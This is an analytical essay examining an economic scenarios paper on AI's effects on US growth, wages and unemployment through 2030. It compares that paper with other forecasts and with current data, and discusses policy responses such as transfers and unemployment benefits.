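Owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. The labor share falls by a quarter, to 0.452, while GDP rises by a third, to 1.324 times its level without AI. Workers as a group therefore earn 0.598 times no-AI GDP (0.452 × 1.324), almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. After inflation, pay in cognitive occupations is roughly 6 percent lower than in mid-2026, while pay in other occupations is about 40 percent higher.

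The paper calls growth of 15.4 percent unprecedented, which is true only of peacetime. US GDP grew by about 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, when war production reduced unemployment to about 2 percent. In the extreme scenario, unemployment instead triples to 11.9 percent, which would be higher than any annual rate since the Great Depression, including the peaks of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis and about 8 percent in 2020.

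By the paper's figures, about 13 percent of the labor force has to leave knowledge work, compared with 2.5 percent in the substantial scenario. About 5 percent have found work in other occupations, and the remaining 8 percent are unemployed. People who already worked in those occupations find jobs more easily than before, and their unemployment rate falls from 5.4 percent to roughly 4 percent.

In this scenario, people still do 57 percent of cognitive work in 2030, some of it with AI, even though the explorer describes AI as more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks and able to do nearly all of them alone. AI performs 48 percent of cognitive work, including 43 percent that it does without a worker.

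### Why additional research adds so little

Higher output also pays for more research, but this adds only about half a percentage point to the 32.4 percent gain in GDP. Three of the paper's equations show why.

In the model, the country spends a set share of its GDP on research. The share rises from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI, so AI increases research only by making GDP larger. Equation 22 is

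Δ ln R = Δ ln Y

where R is research input and Y is GDP. In the extreme scenario in 2030, both are ln 1.324 = 0.28 above the no-AI path.

Equation 23 gives the effect on g, the growth rate of the ideas stock A:

Δ ln g = λ × Δ ln R − (1 − φ) × Δ ln A

Korinek and colleagues set λ at 1, which means that additional researchers don't duplicate each other's work. The term 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and they set it at 2.86, based on a 2020 study by Jones, Nicholas Bloom and two others. At that value, when the stock of ideas is 1 percent larger, the same research effort makes it grow 2.86 percent more slowly.

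The ideas stock is 0.61 percent above the no-AI path in 2030, so Δ ln g = 0.28 − 2.86 × 0.006 = 0.26. Ideas therefore grow 30 percent faster, at 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.67 percent, a difference of only about half a percentage point. The average over the last twelve months is only 2.02 percent, because GDP was closer to the no-AI path earlier in the year.

Equation 24 shows where the ideas stock would end up if research input stayed at its higher level forever:

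Δ ln A* = Δ ln R / 2.86 = 0.28 / 2.86 = 0.098

That is a gain of about 10 percent, but half of it would take some 13 years to arrive.

Korinek and colleagues identify physical tasks as the bottleneck. AI may propose a thousand new battery materials overnight, but someone still has to make and test them. The equations represent this crudely, by assuming that research uses the same mix of work as the rest of the economy. In the model, a software laboratory therefore benefits from AI no more than a construction firm does, even though nearly all of the laboratory's work is cognitive.

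The research effect is small mainly because the economists allow AI to raise research input by no more than a third. By the paper's closed-form solution for the ideas stock, doubling research input from the start of 2027 would put the stock 4.5 percent above the no-AI path by 2030, and a tenfold increase would put it 32 percent above. The 32 percent figure is too high, because a tenfold increase would surely involve some duplicated work and the calculation assumes none (λ = 1).

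### Self-improving AI as an assumption

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help design better AI systems, which then help design still better ones. Anthropic writes in the explorer that the extreme scenario would likely require it. The model does not include this process, but Korinek and colleagues say its gains can be thought of as hard-coded into the gain per instance, which they choose themselves.

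In the extreme scenario, the economists have the gain rise by the same amount every year. This is an odd way to model self-improvement, because a feedback loop should speed up. They would get the same results if ordinary engineering produced the improvement.

Very fast growth in this model requires AI to take over a lot of work quickly, but it does not require AI to become much better at each task. If the gain stayed at its mid-2026 value of 0.45 and the other inputs kept their extreme values, Proposition 1 would put GDP 35 percent above the no-AI path, compared with 43 percent at a gain of 0.80 (both before unemployment). The average wage, however, would be about 4 percent below the no-AI path instead of 6.5 percent above it.

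Self-improvement could also extend AI to new kinds of work or let it do more without supervision. It would have less effect on diffusion, which depends on hospitals, insurers and their regulators as well as AI companies.

### Models in which growth explodes

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek also co-authored, reports a far more dramatic result. It models an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and defines explosive growth as growth whose rate keeps rising. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model heads toward infinity.

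Two feedback loops drive this result. Better technology speeds up further research, and a larger economy can pay for more of it. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

By the same test, the scenarios paper's model is far from an explosion. A 1 percent larger stock of ideas slows the growth of ideas by 2.86 percent. Offsetting this would take 2.86 percent more research, but the larger stock raises GDP, and therefore research, by only about 0.9 percent, so the loop dies out. The loop is much stronger if AI does the research itself, because better software immediately makes every AI doing research more productive, without GDP having to grow first.

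Nobody has settled whether the real self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among its open questions how to measure the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and how to model the taste and vision that research requires. Even an explosion six years away might have little visible effect on GDP by 2030.

Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme scenario with three other accounts of very capable AI. The first is GATE, a 2025 model from Epoch AI in which investment in computing power leads to more automation, and the resulting output pays for more computing power. The second, *AI 2027*, is a narrative by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about an AI company that hands its research over to its own systems. The third is a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Anthropic (2026) cites for scenarios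 in which output doubles but wages collapse.

In the extreme scenario, AI cannot do physical work, which keeps the average wage from collapsing. Electricians and cooks become scarce relative to everything else, and their pay rises. Capable robots would end that scarcity, so the 33.6 percent raise in occupations like these depends on the paper leaving robotics out.

### Weak links

Jones, another of the five economists, has published much lower numbers. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) also expect automation to speed up growth, to at least 5 percent a year at some point in the next 75 years. But in the paper's January version, output is only 4 percent above a path of constant growth by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. Even a version of their model that eventually explodes looks much the same for the first 75 years.

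Their explanation is that tasks are weak links, so the ones that improve slowly hold back the rest. Software, for example, makes up roughly 2 percent of US output. With an elasticity of substitution across tasks of 0.5, free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. He adds that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner, since damaging any one link breaks the chain.

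The extreme scenario has weak links too, so most of the difference comes from two other assumptions, about how fast AI takes over tasks and how much a firm saves when it first automates one. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The benefit comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people. In the extreme scenario, AI's cost advantage in 2030 is already 0.80 in logs.

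In the March version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti find that capital's productivity at the level of tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's. At 3 points a year, a machine that starts out as productive as a worker needs 27 years to gain an advantage of 0.80. AI is improving much faster than the average machine of the past, so it would need less than 27 years, but an advantage that large across nearly half of cognitive work would still be a sharp break with history.

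Jones and Tonetti's figures are also unsettled. The January version of their paper put the difference at 5 points instead of 3, and its results depended on ChatGPT's estimates of the fraction of tasks each industry had automated at different dates. They called that step the weak link in their results.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement over growth largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. The pace of automation seems at least as important. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, makes the same point from the optimists' side. In Jones's fastest case, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, while the blogger expects earlier automation to raise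 it to at least 30 percent. The extreme scenario passes 13 percent growth more than a decade before Jones's fastest case does.

The loop seems to have started in software, judging by OpenAI's figures for research tasks and Anthropic's for merged code. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, explains that software should move first because AI can write, run and revise a program thousands of times entirely on a computer, while testing a drug or a chip requires physical processes.

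For the same reason, progress in software is weak evidence about research in general. Even inside AI companies, completing short assigned tasks is easier than deciding what to study. The two companies' figures make a rising gain per instance more plausible, but they do little to support the assumption that firms throughout the economy will use AI on 60 percent of the work it can help with.

### Whether anyone would buy the output

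Critics of such scenarios often ask who will buy all the goods if AI takes the jobs. The model cannot be used to answer this question because it leaves out slumps in spending.

The simplest form of the objection fails because total pay does not fall in the extreme scenario. Cognitive workers lose pay equal to about 12 percent of no-AI GDP, and workers in other occupations gain roughly as much. Owners of capital have 81 percent more income. They may consume little of it, but they are also financing an enormous construction boom, and spending on servers and concrete creates demand just as consumer spending does.

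A more careful version of the objection is that people may cut their spending before the new jobs appear. In the model, restaurants and builders raise pay and hire displaced workers because the economy is richer. But a laid-off manager cancels a kitchen renovation at once, and colleagues who fear for their own jobs start saving. If enough people do this, builders stop hiring, and the jobs meant to absorb displaced workers don't appear. Unemployment would then be higher than 11.9 percent and growth lower than 15.4 percent.

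Governments and central banks could counter such a slump with benefits and lower interest rates. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework cites evidence that extended unemployment benefits in the Great Recession and the pandemic helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage job search. It also cites research showing that consumption drops sharply when benefits run out. The damage from weak demand would therefore depend mainly on how quickly a government acted, which the scenario doesn't specify.

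### Whether investors could build the capital in time

Too little supply may be a bigger problem than too little demand. To invest about half of GDP every year, as the extreme scenario requires, Americans would have to cut their consumption severely or borrow from abroad on a scale never seen before.

People would also have little reason to save so much at the model's returns, which the paper does not tie to growth. Under a textbook rule, if people value each percentage increase in consumption equally, the return they demand rises one for one with the growth of consumption per person. If the no-AI return of 6.5 percent goes with growth of 1.67 percent, growth of about 15 percent would call for a return of roughly 20 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in the model. At a return near 20 percent, firms would invest far less, so the economy would settle at slower growth and a return between 8.3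 and 20 percent.

Physical construction takes time even when investors want to build quickly. In *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), Anthropic reports that approval to connect a new power plant to the US grid typically takes four to six years and that new transmission lines can take ten years or more. Anthropic published these figures to argue for faster permits. Data centers can sometimes avoid the wait by generating their own power or being built abroad. But a power plant that applied for a grid connection in mid-2026 would usually still be waiting when the scenario ends.

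Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and the investment figures support them. No single input is absurd; an affected share of 0.50, for example, is close to what raters already thought feasible in 2023. But the scenario requires fast diffusion, almost complete automation, no new tasks and a huge supply of capital all at once, within three and a half years. It would be very hard to defend as a forecast for 2030, though it is a useful test of whether public institutions could cope with such a shock, even if the shock comes later or is half as large.

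### Compensating cognitive workers

The test that Korinek and colleagues apply is whether the winners could compensate the losers. Cognitive workers start with 62.4 percent of labor income, which is 0.624 × 0.60 = 37.4 percent of GDP. Their wage is 11.5 percent lower and there are 21.5 percent fewer jobs, so their total pay falls by about 31 percent:

0.31 × 37.4 = 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP

GDP is 32.4 percent larger than it would be without AI, so the gain is almost three times the loss, which equals 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP. Offsetting that loss would require a transfer of 8.8 percent of actual GDP (11.6 / 1.324), or about $3.9 trillion a year, which Korinek and colleagues compare with Social Security and Medicare combined. The remaining gain would equal more than 20 percent of no-AI GDP.

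This calculation overstates what displaced workers lose in the model. It counts every lost cognitive job as lost income, although about four in ten of those workers have found jobs in other occupations. Subtracting their new pay lowers the transfer to between 5 and 6 percent of GDP. Real career changers usually earn less than those in the model, so the true figure is probably between this estimate and the original one.

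Replacing worn-out capital also takes nearly 10 points of the 32.4-point gain, so a transfer of 11.6 points would use about half of what remains. The model relies on investors around the world, and if foreigners financed all the additional capital, they would receive its net return, worth about 16 percent of no-AI GDP. Americans would be left with a gain of about 6 percent, too little to pay the transfer of 11.6 percent. If Americans financed the capital themselves, they would keep the return but would first have to consume less for years.

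Raising the money would also be difficult. Funding the full transfer with a tax on capital income would take about a quarter of net returns, on top of existing taxes. That would lower the return investors keep from 8.3 to 6.2 percent, below the 6.5 percent they earn without AI. If they respond to the after-tax return as the model assumes they respond to the rental price, most of the additional capital would not be invested. A tax on consumption, or one limited to capital that existed before the boom, would discourage new investment much less.

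Korinek and colleagues do not predict such a transfer. They say that no transfer on this scale has ever followed a technological change, and that most American regions hurt by Chinese imports received no compensation.

### Policies for high unemployment

Anthropic's framework ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that accompanies the framework, Anthropic also commits $200 million to research on economic policies and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers.

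- **At about 5 percent unemployment,** the government would extend investment accounts to all working-age adults, beginning with young people and workers in exposed jobs, and allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies. It would also offer wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs.
- **At about 10 percent,** unemployment benefits would last longer automatically in every state, and people who had used them up would receive monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to slow displacement, provided they applied to all firms.
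- **Above historical peaks,** benefits would move toward a common floor instead of following a person's former pay. Possible sources of money include higher capital gains taxes, a broad consumption tax and levies on AI use. Possible ways to distribute it include a basic income and a public fund that owns stakes in AI companies. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies at this level.

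The extreme scenario's 11.9 percent is above the second level and, by postwar standards, in the third. A common floor would cost less than the transfer in the paper, but it would not fully replace a well-paid manager's lost income. Longer unemployment benefits would also not cover roughly a third of the loss, which comes from lower pay for people who still have jobs.

The investment accounts suit a future in which nearly all the gains go to capital, but they would grow too slowly to help by 2030. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts cannot make up for permanent job losses that come soon. A public fund would have to own about a quarter of the country's capital to pay $3.9 trillion a year out of net returns.

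The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for these policies. In the paper's test of the extreme scenario with fully flexible pay, overall unemployment is only 3.1 percent, even though pay for cognitive work is 42 percent lower than it would be without AI. The rate would also stay below 10 percent if many displaced people stopped looking for work. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, labor force participation and labor's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them.

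The framework reports mixed evidence for several of the measures. Wage insurance increased employment in the United States but did less well in Canada and Germany. Tax credits for firms that keep and retrain workers can preserve jobs in a crisis, but they can also keep unproductive firms in business.

The most contentious proposal is to slow displacement. Cochrane's objection to the economists' July statement, that governments would be steering a technology before they understood it, applies fully here. A rule that slowed automation would also slow the growth that is supposed to pay for the transfers. Acemoglu's position leads to the opposite criticism, that if AI development aims to replace people, a government that waits for 10 percent unemployment before acting has let companies decide the technology's direction. Anthropic has a stake in both arguments, since taxes on AI use would reduce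 its revenue, while a rule that bound every firm would spare it from slowing down alone.

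## How likely each scenario is, by other forecasts and by the economic data so far

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, and write that nobody can yet rule out any of them. That is a weak claim, since it also holds for an outcome with a one-in-a-hundred chance. McCrory, one of the five economists, told Brown that people have some control over which scenario happens, so the scenarios are meant for planning. Other researchers have given odds, dates and growth rates. Most economists among them expect growth close to the modest scenario's, while some people who study AI's capabilities expect changes that could lead to the extreme one.

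### Economists, AI experts and superforecasters

The most detailed forecasts are in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people whose predictions of world events were unusually accurate in past tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

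Participants first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. Superforecasters put rapid progress at 12.6 percent and the public at 18.1 percent. Participants then forecast the economy twice, once overall and once assuming rapid AI progress. The table shows the median forecasts of GDP growth.

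| GDP growth, % a year | Overall, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Growth between 2024 and 2029 averages roughly 2.3 percent a year in the modest scenario, 3.2 percent in the substantial and 6.2 percent in the extreme. These averages are far below the scenarios' final growth rates because growth accelerates mostly at the end. The median economist's overall forecast of 2.5 percent is a little above the modest scenario. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects about as much growth as in the substantial scenario, where AI performs only an eighth of the economy's task instances.

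The economists' answers also suggest roughly how unlikely they consider the extreme scenario's growth. Karger and colleagues combined the ranges that individual economists gave for a world of rapid AI progress, and the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of growth above 6.4 percent. Multiplying that by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives a 1.4 percent chance of both. The overall chance of growth this fast is probably somewhat higher, because it could also happen with moderate AI progress.

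Economists most often explained their caution by saying that new technologies take time to spread, as electricity and the personal computer did. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecasts also imply less extra investment than the scenarios paper assumes. Rapid progress raises their median forecast for GDP growth by 0.8 percentage points a year and their forecast for total factor productivity growth by the same amount. In the substantial scenario, the GDP gain is more than two and a half times the productivity gain, mainly because investors add so much capital. Part of the difference arises because the economists expect people to leave the labor force, which the paper's model rules out. They forecast that 59.3 percent of adults will be working or looking for work in 2030 if progress is rapid, compared with 61.0 percent in their overall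 forecast.

### Why rapid progress is not the extreme scenario

The 14 percent is the probability of rapid AI progress, not of the extreme scenario. Karger and colleagues told participants that their three levels of progress describe what AI can do, and that regulation or social norms could delay its use. The extreme scenario also requires very wide use, almost complete automation and an enormous amount of capital. Rapid progress could therefore come with any of the paper's three economic outcomes.

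Rapid progress also requires more of AI than the extreme scenario does in some ways. It includes capable robots, which the scenarios paper leaves out, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The extreme scenario requires AI to be useful for only about four fifths of cognitive work, so it could in principle happen with moderate progress if firms adopted AI very quickly. The scenarios also end at the start of 2030, while the survey's levels describe the end of that year.

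The survey is better evidence on why growth forecasts differ so much. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. In the scenarios paper's terms, they disagree more about diffusion, savings per task, automation and capital than about the affected share.

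Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey, so the participants may be unusual in ways that weighting by experience and region cannot correct. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit. The survey ended in February 2026, before most of the year's progress in AI.

### Forecasts based on AI's capabilities

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a standing panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. It defines this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such AI exists. Assuming that happens,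 the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median superforecaster said 2047.

Although these dates are compatible with the extreme scenario, in which people still do more than half of cognitive work, they suggest that the panel would be surprised if AI took over as much work by 2030 as that scenario assumes. But the panel underestimated progress on software tasks. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

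The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects far faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

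Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI has multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent. A forecast that changes this much because of one estimate is fragile, especially as METR would not be surprised if the overall speedup were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

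The group's record is another reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the speed their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Other people have also moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and notes that many skeptics remain. These forecasters are reacting to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

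If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, the affected share will reach its ceiling of 0.624. But if the diffusion share were still only 0.20 in 2030, AI would perform 12.5 percent of task instances (0.624 × 0.20), about the same as in the substantial scenario. Reaching the extreme scenario's 30 percent would take a diffusion share of 0.48. A forecast of capability alone therefore does not imply the extreme scenario, though very capable AI would probably speed up its own adoption, since a firm could ask it to reorganize the work.

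Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, expects this combination of fast progress and slower use. NPR places him between AI experts, who tend to expect AI to spread quickly, and economists, who are more cautious. The economic effect could still be large if he is right. With the modest scenario's diffusion share of 0.20 and the extreme scenario's values for everything else, the paper's Proposition 1 implies GDP about 12 percent above the no-AI path before accounting for unemployment, a larger gain than in the substantial scenario. Slow adoption keeps the effect modest only if AI also saves less on each task or leaves more of the work to people.

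Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described an outcome closer to the extreme scenario. In 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and, according to Karger and colleagues, push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Only the extreme scenario reaches that range, with unemployment at 11.9 percent. But Amodei gave no probability, so his warning cannot be treated as an alternative to the economists' forecasts.

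### What GDP growth shows so far

Recent growth figures could be used to support almost any scenario, depending on the quarter chosen. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter and 2.2 percent in the second. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) puts growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 0.2 percent.

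The paper's first-order formulas give annualized growth in the second half of 2026 of about 2.2 percent in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial and 4.4 percent in the extreme. Growth in the third quarter looks like the extreme scenario and growth in the second quarter like the modest one, while growth at the end of 2025 is below even the path without AI. AI's role in the economy cannot have changed that much within a year, so the swings reflect ordinary changes in investment, trade and government spending.

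The bureau also revises its estimates. A month before the November release, it had put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. The revision of 0.9 percentage points is almost as large as the difference in 2027 GDP growth between the modest scenario (2.2 percent) and the substantial scenario (3.3 percent), calculated by the same formulas. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, reports an early estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter. Averaging over several quarters removes some of this noise, but growth often varies by more than a percentage point from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI.

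Labor productivity should be a better guide, since AI is supposed to let each worker produce more. The labor force has been shrinking, so most of the growth in the third quarter must have come from more output per worker. But output per worker also jumps when sales rise before firms can hire, and one strong quarter is not enough to tell this from a lasting gain.

### Data centers are not productivity

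Building data centers raises GDP even if nobody uses the AI inside them to work faster. The model leaves out this source of demand, so an economist has to subtract it from the GDP data before comparing the data with the model.

The building boom adds less to GDP than companies spend on it, because imported equipment does not count as US output. A dollar spent on foreign-made chips raises investment and imports equally, so GDP stays the same.

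Construction spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising, but a productivity gain lasts and grows as more people use AI.

The boom probably explains part of the strong third quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis attributes the acceleration mainly to investment, and imports grew faster than in the second quarter. The boom is also creating jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that manufacturing added 13,000 jobs in November, which he partly credits to AI investment. Construction added 8,000. Employment in these occupations is also expected to grow in the scenarios, but there the cause is that AI has made the whole economy richer.

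### What the labor market shows so far

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The government also lowered its job count for September and October by 78,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labor force, which shrank by 1 million in a year, Rainey reports. The participation rate was 61.8 percent, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). It has already fallen half as far as the economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected it to fall between January 2025 and 2030.

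None of this is clear evidence that AI is displacing workers. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, calls the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want to work already have jobs. Unemployment, at 4.0 percent, is only slightly above the model's normal level of 3.8 percent.

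The labor force is shrinking, but the paper's no-AI baseline assumes it grows by 0.33 percent a year. A loss of 1 million people is a fall of about 0.6 percent. With a labor share of 60 percent, the gap between the two rates lowers potential GDP growth by roughly half a percentage point. That is more than AI adds to growth in any year of the modest scenario, so an economist who compared actual GDP with the published paths could miss AI's effect entirely.

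Studies of particular groups of workers avoid some of these problems by comparing jobs that AI affects with jobs that it doesn't. In the best-known study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records and found that after generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other workers, while older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, pay in the exposed jobs rose, which suggests that firms were keeping experienced people and hiring fewer beginners.

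Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark. If AI were the cause, the decline should have been larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, but it wasn't. Firms could be hiring fewer beginners in anticipation of AI, which would weaken the link with actual use. Higher interest rates and weaker demand for certain services are at least as plausible as explanations, since they would affect occupations exposed to AI whether or not an employer used it.

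Broader measures have changed less. Massenkoff and McCrory, whose exposure measure supplies the model's starting value, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, though they saw tentative signs that hiring of young people had slowed. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Gimbel and colleagues, which found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable, and a 2026 study by Davis, which found that employment in highly exposed sectors had grown more slowly than elsewhere but that wages in those sectors had not fallen.

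Even if AI caused the entire decline in employment among young workers, that decline would fit the modest scenario, in which cognitive employment falls by 0.5 percent by 2030. If people aged 22 to 25 hold about 7 percent of the jobs in these occupations, losing 13 percent of those jobs would reduce total employment in the occupations by 0.9 percent. A small average loss can therefore be serious for people starting their careers.

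Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's weak effects so far could mean either that its effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. It is not possible to tell which from the present data, because all three scenarios start from the same AI use in mid-2026 and mostly diverge after 2027.

### What to measure in 2027

Korinek told Brown that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves, how quickly it spreads and how much it raises productivity. The extreme scenario should be the easiest to test early, because so much would have to change in 2027 alone. The table shows what the paper's curves and first-order formulas imply for that year. The extreme scenario's figures take into account that displaced workers would find new jobs slowly.

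| Change during 2027 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of task instances, multiplied by | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| GDP growth, % | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Investment beyond the no-AI path, % of GDP | 1 | 7 | over 20 |

Investment is probably the quickest test of the extreme scenario, since the government publishes investment data every quarter. Additional investment worth a fifth of GDP would be too large to overlook or to attribute to a data revision. If investment rises by only a few percent of GDP in 2027 and growth stays below 4 percent, the paper's extreme path will no longer be plausible. Very fast growth could still come later, but reaching it by the start of 2030 would require an even more abrupt acceleration than the paper assumes.

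Telling the modest and substantial scenarios apart will take longer, and GDP is a poor tool for it. Surveying the same workers every few months about which tasks they did with AI, and how often, would be better. The survey would be useful even if the first answers were wrong by a factor of two, because the scenarios differ in how fast AI use grows. Growth of less than 50% in AI's share of work in 2027 would count against the substantial scenario, while a doubling would count against the modest one.

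More use of AI would not by itself confirm the substantial scenario, because people may save little time on each task. Researchers would also need to measure finished work in ordinary occupations such as accounting and insurance, as Demirer and colleagues did with software releases. A gain per instance near 0.10 would suggest so-so automation, which fits neither the modest nor the substantial scenario.

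Differences in pay and unemployment between cognitive and other occupations are more informative than the overall unemployment rate. A recession usually hits construction and manufacturing hard, whereas AI in the model hurts cognitive workers and helps everyone else. By 2030, pay in other occupations rises relative to cognitive pay by less than 1 percent in the modest scenario, about 6 percent in the substantial and about 50 percent in the extreme. Unemployment among cognitive workers rises noticeably in the substantial scenario but hardly changes in the modest one. If neither relative pay nor relative unemployment had moved by the end of 2028, the substantial scenario would be in serious doubt.

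The modest scenario would be in doubt if output per worker grew more than a percentage point faster than its usual 1.67 percent in both 2027 and 2028, with no recession beforehand and after subtracting the effect of the investment boom. One such year could be luck, but two in a row, together with rapidly growing use of AI and falling relative pay in cognitive jobs, would be hard to explain unless AI were having a larger effect than the modest scenario assumes.
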